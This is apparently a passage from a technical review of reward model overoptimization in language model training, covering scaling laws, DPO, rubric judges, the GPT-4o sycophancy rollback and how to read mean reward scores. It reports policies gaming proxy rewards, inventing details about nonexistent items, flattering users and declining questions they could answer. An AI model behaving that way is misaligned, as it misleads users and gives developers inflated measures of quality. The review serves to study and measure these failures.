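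Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which light-tailed errors can't cause if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because real errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for responses more than one standard deviation from average quality and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest, so it averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the expected quality of a response is 0.88 if its score is 2, 0.45 if its score is 3 and only 0.29 if its score is 4. Excellent responses are so rare that middling ones with large positive errors outnumber them at these scores. At still higher scores, expected quality slowly rises again but never exceeds 1.

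*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The team made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to a power of 6, 8 or 10. At a power of 8, a score of 1 stays the same and a score of 2 becomes 256. The order of the responses doesn't change, so neither does pairwise accuracy. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With penalties based on Rényi divergence, which penalize more heavily a policy that makes a few responses vastly more probable, it rose and then leveled off. The team tested one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 128 prompts, with a fairly small reward model as the gold standard, so it is unclear how well the Rényi penalties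 would work at larger scale.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of preference data, so developers had no rule for how far to optimize with a given dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived such a formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their model assumes that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A dataset contains M comparisons, each showing which of two responses is better, with or without noise.

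Two limits apply to the gain in gold reward. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), as in the calculation above for a normal distribution. The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so it can only expect average quality from those. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Together,

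gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this limit. The attainable gain therefore grows as √min(log M, K), and the sensible KL budget is about log(pM). A larger budget increases the risk of overoptimization without adding to the attainable gain, while a smaller one wastes data.

More data raises the maximum gain slowly because the budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every response is relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons allow a budget of 7.1 nats and a gain of at most 3.8σ. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the budget is 13.3 nats and the maximum gain is 5.2σ, an increase of 37%.

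To test the role of M, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward best-of-n reached at any n. The table shows how much of the variation in this peak each formula explained for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels.

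| Peak gold reward grows with | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

√log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation across all proxy sizes, both with noiseless labels and with about a third of the labels reversed. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. The two fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, while √log M fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

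The experiment used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The team selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the law is untested for reinforcement learning. It is also untested for human preferences.

This law does not include the decline seen in Gao and colleagues' curves. The proof uses a proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the data. Average proxy reward then equals average gold reward under every policy that the data can produce, so extra optimization does not help, but it does no harm. This equality is not guaranteed for a trained reward model, and optimizing against one can lower the gold reward, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

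### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also overoptimizes, even though it uses no separate reward model whose score the policy could exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, at seven regularization strengths. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones.

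For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose regularization, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fit about as well as the formula.

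A DPO policy is also an implicit reward model. Its score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, the accuracy of this score on preference pairs had little or no relationship with the win rate. The DPO loss compares only the two responses in each training pair, so it places few constraints on responses outside the data. Training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as long as the rejected one's falls more, and the lost probability goes to text that no rater has compared.

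## What does exploitation look like in the responses?

Overoptimization curves show when score and quality diverge, but not what the policy's responses look like at that point. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap and then searched the responses for what produced the extra score. The paper takes the term "rent" from economics, where it means income gained without producing anything of value in return, for example by winning favors from a regulator. In the paper's analogy, the policy is a firm, the proxy reward model is its regulator, and rent is proxy reward that gold reward does not match.

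### The capture index

The team trained two small policies, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, against each of two proxy reward models built on the same two base models. They ran each of the four combinations three times. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so the team trained it on 3,000 preference pairs and the Llama proxy on 20,000. Both then reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. The gold reward was the average score from two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters, and it also supplied the preference labels. Two judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs.

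The team converted all scores to z-scores, using one set of responses from the starting policies. The capture index is then

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward).

Suppose training raises proxy reward by 2.0 and gold reward by 1.2. The index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the gain in proxy reward is not matched by a gain in gold reward. If the proxy gain grows to 2.4 while the gold gain stays at 1.2, the index rises to 0.5. If the gold gain then halves to 0.6, the index rises to 0.75. It exceeds 1 only when gold reward falls below its starting level.

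After 600 training steps, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policy and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policy. The team thinks the Llama policy scored worse because it started weaker and could achieve less real quality. Sharing a base model with the proxy made almost no difference to the index.

Gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the score kept rising, and the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Across the runs, gold reward finished no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The team credits the KL penalty for this. Its main evidence is a single run with a looser penalty, but gold reward fell by 0.067 in that run, which is within the range of the standard runs.

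Some of the unbacked score is the regression effect of any noisy measurement. The proxies' scores correlated with gold reward at about 0.71, which alone would give a capture index of about 0.29 if both rewards were normally distributed. Best-of-n sampling produced indices between 0.24 and 0.37 in the same four combinations. The Qwen policy's final index of 0.41 is therefore only moderately above what selection on a noisy score would give, while the Llama policy's is well above it.

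### Inventing details or avoiding the question

To see what the policies had learned, the team asked them about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, with names built from random syllables. One question asked for the key provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response to such a question is that the item cannot be verified. The team also asked 300 ordinary factual questions, and a language model labeled all the responses.

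| Policy | Invented details about nonexistent items | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% | 21% |
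| Llama, trained with the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The two proxies had the same accuracy and learned from labels by the same gold reward, but they had opposite effects on the policies. Policies trained with the Qwen proxy answered nearly every question and made up answers when they didn't have the correct one. They had usually done this before, so training mainly removed the exceptions. The Llama proxy changed behavior far more, and policies trained with it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They made up less, but they also stopped answering questions they had been able to answer, and every policy in the table ended up with fewer correct answers than it started with.

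The proxies' scores explain much of this. On the starting policies' responses, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, although the inventions' gold reward was about 0.8 to 1.1 lower. The Llama proxy scored the two about equally on the Qwen policy's responses, and by the end of training it scored inventions about half a standard deviation lower. The scores explain the Llama policy's results less well. The Llama proxy initially scored that policy's inventions 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet training still made inventions much rarer, perhaps because advice on where to look scored even higher.

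### Formatting and length

The team also measured how much of the unearned score came from easily visible features. They used eight rewriting rules, each of which removed one feature, such as Markdown formatting, disclaimers or a closing summary, and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then compared each response's score before and after the rewrite to see how much of the unearned score disappeared.

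Formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent when the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen proxy, and for 8% when the Llama policy trained with it. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of outside resources for about 5%. The 35% share built up during training. At step 100 it was −20%, which means that formatting raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward. As the policy used more formatting, the proxy went from under-rewarding it to over-rewarding it. Best-of-n sampling from the starting policy showed no rent from formatting.

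Rewrites barely change length, so the team estimated the effect of length from the three runs of each combination, which gave answers of different lengths to the same prompt at the same step. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the added rent. The share was largest for the Qwen policy trained with the Llama proxy, whose average response grew from 218 tokens to 847. These shares are correlations, and they overlap with the shares for formatting because formatted answers are often longer.

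Length and the eight rules together explained at most about half of the unearned score. A developer who controlled for length and stripped out the Markdown would still miss about half or more of it, including the part that came from invented facts. The responses would also look normal on a quick read. Self-praise was rare, and the team found no text addressed to the grader. Most of the features associated with unearned score, such as bullet points, disclaimers and suggested resources, are also common in good answers.

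Preference training increases formatting in larger public models too. In three series of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3), the prevalence of formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in a final stage that used automatically checkable rewards. Readers often like structured answers, so these results don't show how much of the increase is exploitation.

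### Why flattery did not grow

Sycophancy can mean flattery in general, but experiments often use a narrower definition that is easier to test. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled in the prompt. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to their factual questions, such as "I think the answer is [incorrect], but I'm really not sure." Before training, the hint raised the share of wrong choices by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy, among responses that chose either the right answer or the suggested wrong one. Training hardly changed the effect, which afterwards ranged from 49 to 67 points.

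The proxy reward model overrated responses that agreed with a user's wrong hint. Their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than that of responses that didn't follow the hint, but their proxy reward was about the same.

Reinforcement learning makes a response more common only if it scores higher than the alternatives for the same prompt. Suppose one response corrects the user and another agrees. Both get a proxy reward of 1.0, but the gold reward is 1.0 for the correction and 0 for the agreement. The agreeing response's score is entirely unearned, but it is no higher than the correction's, so training neither encourages nor discourages agreement. With invented details, by contrast, the Qwen proxy scored the worse response higher. Training may also have had little effect on flattery because the prompts rarely contained false beliefs. The team expects that flattery would grow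 with a reward model that scored agreement higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI may have run into such a case with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company rolled out an update to the model on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

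OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually points to a real problem, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen without a fault in the primary signal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

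Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the model because the users in the A/B test had reacted well. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the behavior was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

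Press reports suggest that OpenAI had a clearer warning of sycophancy than its own account describes. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that users preferred the winning candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, based on New York Times reporting, adds that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

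OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the episode was reward hacking, though people often cite it as a case. The company published no reward curves, no scores for flattering and candid answers to the same prompt, and no results from a model trained without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell whether the training score rose while quality fell, or how much the new signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The combined reward may have favored flattery from the start, in which case even light training on it would have made the model more flattering. The account does show why a favorable user test was weak evidence. Both the test and the new reward signal relied on users' immediate approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

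A year later, OpenAI did publish a comparison of scores, in a case with much lower stakes. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI compared training responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality favored the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI didn't report how large the difference was, and the responses may have differed in other ways too.

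OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures also increased without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. Removing a faulty reward does not undo what a model has already learned from it, and later models can pick up the same habit. Some of the responses ended up in the training data for later models, and GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

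### Do written rubrics avoid the problem?

Rubrics at least show what earns a reward. In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their combined weight divided by the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response judged to meet only the first and last criteria gets 0.7. This reward can still be wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters.

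Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

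With the weak judge, the share of credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training score kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off. On HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450, and the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Some of those rejections may be the panel's mistakes, because the stronger judge matched human experts about as well as the panel members did.

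The wrongly credited responses typically met only part of a compound requirement, left the required point unstated, or covered the general topic without making the specific claim. Both judges made these kinds of errors in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

The stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with that judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. It then rated the trained model about 1 point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The trained model's responses had almost tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% penalized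 errors or unwanted content. A model trained on such a rubric can therefore raise its score substantially by adding claims, with little penalty if they are false.

The size of that reversal depends partly on the instructions. The team told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

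Longer training can turn a plateau into a clear decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and graded it on separate test questions every 20 steps. On hard medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit.

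The team tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no template would reliably earn the same credit each time. Leaving out half of the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. This improvement is modest and based on one training run per setting.

In both experiments, the stronger judges are also language models, and their errors could change as the responses change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided some of this uncertainty by adding a known flaw to the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. They tested each feature on general instructions and on medical questions. In six of the eight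 runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus leveled off or fell. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, a model trained without a bonus 47.4, and one trained with the bonus for self-praise 36.1.

No exploitation appeared in the other two runs. The researchers think the policy hardly ever produced the rewarded behavior in those settings, so training would have had nothing to reinforce. In the six runs where exploitation did appear, it began between steps 68 and 478, and it tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. A run without exploitation may therefore mean only that the policy hasn't yet produced the behavior that the flaw rewards.

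Better rubrics would presumably help, since the two experiments on medical and science questions used automatically generated ones for training. On the difficult pairs in *RubricBench*, judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. But that benchmark tests judges on fixed responses, not on responses from a policy trained to satisfy them. Even the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench put 76% of their weight on what an answer should contain, probably because it is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could go wrong.

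## What can a rise in the mean score show?

Developers often summarize progress by reporting that a new model has a higher mean reward model score than the old one. How much this shows depends on whether both models answered the same prompts, how the gain is distributed across those prompts, and whether the developer used the same reward model to build the new model.

### Two models on the same prompts

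When two models answer the same prompts, each prompt's arbitrary offset cancels in the difference between their mean scores, so the difference is meaningful even though neither score is on its own. The offsets are only sure to cancel if everything the reward model reads before the response is the same for both models. If it also reads each model's system prompt, and those differ, the offsets may differ too.

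Offsets also affect how precise a comparison looks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation s across n prompts, the standard error of their mean is s/√n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

For example, suppose two models answer the same 400 prompts. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 across prompts, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the new model's mean is 0.6 higher. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives a standard error of √(100/400 + 100/400) = 0.71 and an interval from −0.8 to 2.0. But the per-prompt differences between the two models' scores have a variance of only 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 20, so the paired standard error is √(20/400) = 0.22, and the interval,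 from 0.2 to 1.0, excludes zero.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that pairing narrows the interval when the two models tend to score high on the same prompts. With reward models, part of that agreement may come from the offsets, which both models share. The offsets widen the unpaired interval but don't affect the paired one.

The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If several prompts concern the same document or continue the same conversation, they should count as a cluster. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Several responses to one prompt are not independent either, so a developer should average them before computing the standard error across prompts. Extra responses reduce the noise from sampling responses,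 but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers, four responses per question halve the variance, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Published intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported. Even a correct interval covers only chance variation in the prompts and responses, not error in the reward model.

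### An average of log odds

Because each score gap is a log odds under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two models' mean scores is an average of log odds. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use this identity to show what RLHF optimizes. For a response y and opponents y′ drawn from another model,

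average of log[p / (1 − p)] = average of [r(y) − r(y′)] = r(y) − average of r(y′),

where p is the chance that raters prefer y to y′. The last term doesn't depend on y, so maximizing the average score is the same as maximizing the average log odds of winning.

Log odds exaggerate changes in probability near 0% and 100%. Raising the score by 1 takes a 50% chance of winning to 73% but a 99% chance only to 99.6%, and both changes add the same amount to the mean. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn that this may be undesirable, because a policy then gets as much reward for the small gain as for the large one.

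As a result, the mean score can rise while raters prefer the old model. Suppose the new model scores 0.4 lower on nine prompts and 5 higher on the tenth. The mean difference is

(9 × −0.4 + 5) / 10 = 0.14.

The predicted chance that raters prefer the new response is σ(−0.4) = 0.401 on each of the nine prompts and σ(5) = 0.993 on the tenth. The expected win rate is

(9 × 0.401 + 0.993) / 10 = 0.46.

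Raters would choose the old model's response 54% of the time. Applying σ to the mean difference gives σ(0.14) = 0.53, which wrongly puts the new model ahead.

More data would not remove the conflict between the mean score and the win rate. If the same pattern held over 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the mean difference would run from 0.04 to 0.24, and the interval for the expected win rate from 45% to 47%. The mean score would be significantly higher and the win rate significantly below half. A new model could produce this pattern by fixing a rare failure that almost everyone dislikes, such as garbled text, while making its ordinary answers slightly worse. A developer could notice the problem from the median difference, which is −0.4.

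### Mean score or win rate?

Some researchers conclude that win rate is the right measure for preference data. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that if preference data contain only the order of responses, any change to the scores that keeps the order fits those data equally well. Such a change can reverse which of two mean scores is higher.

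Suppose a prompt has a good, a middling and a bad response, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. One model always gives the middling response, for a mean of 1. Another gives the good one half the time and the bad one half the time, for a mean of 1.5. If the good response scored 1.5 instead of 3, the three responses would rank the same, but the second model's mean would fall to 0.75, below the first model's. With either set of scores, each model gives the higher-scoring response in half of the comparisons. The sets differ in how often the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose the good response over the middling one, which is 88% of the time if the good response scores 3 and 62% if it scores 1.5. A comparison of means therefore relies on the Bradley–Terry model being right, as well as on the raters' votes.

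Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a true numerical reward exists when nobody observes one. They call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct" and use win rate instead.

There is also an argument that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support without further assumptions. The data consist of prompts, pairs of responses and votes. Suppose an evaluation counts each prompt and response as often as it occurs, and gives a model credit that depends only on the vote. It can then give one amount, u, for a win and a smaller amount, v, for a loss. If raters prefer the model's response with probability p, its expected credit is

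up + v(1 − p) = v + (u − v)p.

This is a straight line in p, so averaging it over prompts ranks models exactly as their win rates against the same opponent do.

An evaluation could average p, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, or some function of p. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues study functions that never fall as p rises. Averaging p itself gives the win rate, and averaging its log odds gives the mean score difference. But averaging a curved function such as the log odds requires knowing p for each pair, and one vote per pair isn't enough to estimate it. The Bradley–Terry model supplies p by assuming that its log odds equal the difference between the two responses' scores.

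The main objection to win rate is that it ignores the size of an improvement. A model that formats nine answers better and recommends a dangerous drug dose in the tenth could win 90% of comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that how often people choose a response can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. If each response has a value on a real scale, such as a rating from 0 to 4 or the number of tests a program passes, the mean uses information that win rate discards.

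This objection doesn't justify averaging the scores of a reward model trained on preferences, because log odds measure how reliably raters choose a response, not how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also reports that the Bradley–Terry model poorly predicted how labelers rated responses directly. Meta's scores for Llama 2 agreed with human ratings, so some reward models may capture magnitude reasonably well, but a developer has to check this before relying on it.

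When every response is either right or wrong, mean score and win rate rank models in the same order. If ties count as half a win, a model with accuracy a has a win rate of 1/2 + (a − b)/2 against a model with accuracy b. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% therefore gives a win rate of 55% against the old model.

### Converting scores to percentiles

A developer can turn reward model scores into a win rate by converting each one to a percentile. For each prompt, the developer draws, say, 100 responses from the reference model and finds the share that score lower than the new model's response. If 80 of them do, the percentile is 0.80. The average percentile over all prompts estimates how often the new model's response outscores a randomly drawn reference response. The reference model's own average is 0.5.

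*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses this conversion because the range of raw scores varies by prompt, which makes it hard to judge whether a gain in score justifies generating more responses. Percentiles always run from 0 to 1. They remove each prompt's offset and scale, so a prompt with scores from −20 to 40 can't outweigh one with scores from 0 to 1.

The conversion discards the size of every gap. A lead of 0.01 over a reference response counts as a full win, just as a lead of 10 does, so a response that narrowly outscores all 100 reference responses still gets 1.00. In the ten-prompt example, counting only which response scored higher would give the new model a win rate of 10%, which is how often the reward model ranked its response first. The predicted probabilities give 46%, which is an estimate of how often raters would choose the new response,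 but it is reliable only if the reward model is well calibrated.

Percentiles are also unnecessary when scores already have the same meaning on every prompt. Jacobson and colleagues note that when scores measure correctness, raw scores can be used to maximize average accuracy, while percentiles measure how well the model does compared with its usual answers to each prompt.

### When the same reward model trained the policy

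Best-of-n sampling shows how much the procedure itself can raise the score. Gui and colleagues prove that, ignoring ties, the selected response outscores a fresh response from the starting model with probability n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the fresh response all come from the same model, so the fresh one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. The win rate is 80% for best-of-4 and 94% for best-of-16.

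This proof holds even if the reward model is bad. If it assigned every response a random number, best-of-16 would still win 94% of the time by those numbers, but people would see no improvement. A reported win rate of 94%, measured by the same reward model that selected the responses, therefore shows only that the selection worked as designed.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, compared the reward model scores of selected responses with their accuracy. They used 512 responses from each of three language models to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. As the reward model selected from more candidates, the mean score of the selected responses kept rising, while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

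Reinforcement learning has no equally simple formula, but it also changes the policy in whatever way raises the score. A higher mean after training shows that the optimization worked and the policy now produces responses that this reward model scores more highly. Checking for a rise helps find faults, since a score that doesn't rise suggests a bug, a poor learning rate or too strong a penalty. But a higher mean is weak evidence of better quality, because exploiting the reward model would also raise it.

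Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem, because a policy that has learned to pad answers or invent details can do so on new prompts too, and the same reward model will overrate those responses. Such a test can show that the policy hasn't merely memorized high-scoring responses to its training prompts.

*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators trained to draw images containing specified words, with a reward for text that a recognition program could read. People chose the best image from among those made by the original model and several trained ones. The model with the highest reward, 0.95, won 8% of the comparisons on image quality. A model trained with the same method to a reward of 0.87 won 18%, and the original model won 33%. The model with the highest reward won most often on text accuracy, although 83% of those comparisons were ties. Its training had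 improved the text, which the reward measured, but made the rest of the image worse.

### When it filtered the data or chose the checkpoint

A reward model can also influence a policy indirectly, by selecting the policy's training examples. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in machine translation, where evaluation metrics play the role of reward models. They trained small Gemma models on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One model learned from a random sample, and each of the others from the examples that a particular metric scored highest. The table shows results for translation from English to Chinese. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, was not used for filtering.

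| How the training data were chosen | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| By CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| By xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| By MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

On each filtering metric, the model trained on data selected with that metric scored highest, so these scores can't show which filter was best. But every model trained on filtered data beat the one trained on random data on all four measures, including BLEU. The improvement over random data was therefore probably real, though its size may be inflated on each filtering metric.

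The same team found much more disagreement when they used a metric to choose the final translation from 20 candidates. Choosing with COMET, a related metric, raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. According to a published conversion, a gap of this size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2, and another learned metric, BLEURT, fell slightly. BLEU can penalize good translations that use different words, so its fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. However, a comparison with human ratings on a later test also showed that selection had distorted COMET's scores, so the conversion to human preference no longer applied to translations chosen with COMET.

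Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint, a saved version of the policy from some point in training, adds another error. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each one's measured mean has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest mean will be about 0.31 above the true value on average, which can look like an improvement even though the checkpoints are equally good. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this error, but not a bias in the reward model. If the checkpoint scored highest because it writes longer answers, it will benefit from the same bias on the new prompts.

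Choosing among ten checkpoints by score optimizes the score far less than thousands of training steps do. If the policy was trained on some other objective, a higher mean is reasonable evidence of improvement, though the increase is probably somewhat inflated. If the policy was trained against the same reward model, its score will usually keep rising, and choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint will tend to select the most overoptimized one.

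### When the reward model had no part in building the policy

A reward model that had no role in training or selection gives the strongest evidence of the three. A rise in its paired mean predicts that raters like those who supplied its training data would favor the new model, in average log odds. Its scores can still be wrong, but the development process did not optimize for responses that it overrates.

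Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose the errors in the score differences are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. Over 900 prompts, the error in the mean difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. But if the new model writes longer answers and the reward model adds 0.3 for the extra length, the mean difference will be 0.3 too high however many prompts the developer uses.

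Accuracy on individual pairs is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a reward model compares language models. Research on translation metrics treats these as separate abilities, and Gehrmann points out that they don't always go together. A reward model with large random errors may still rank two language models correctly over enough prompts. If a reward model has a small bias, it may consistently favor the worse language model even though it is right on most pairs.

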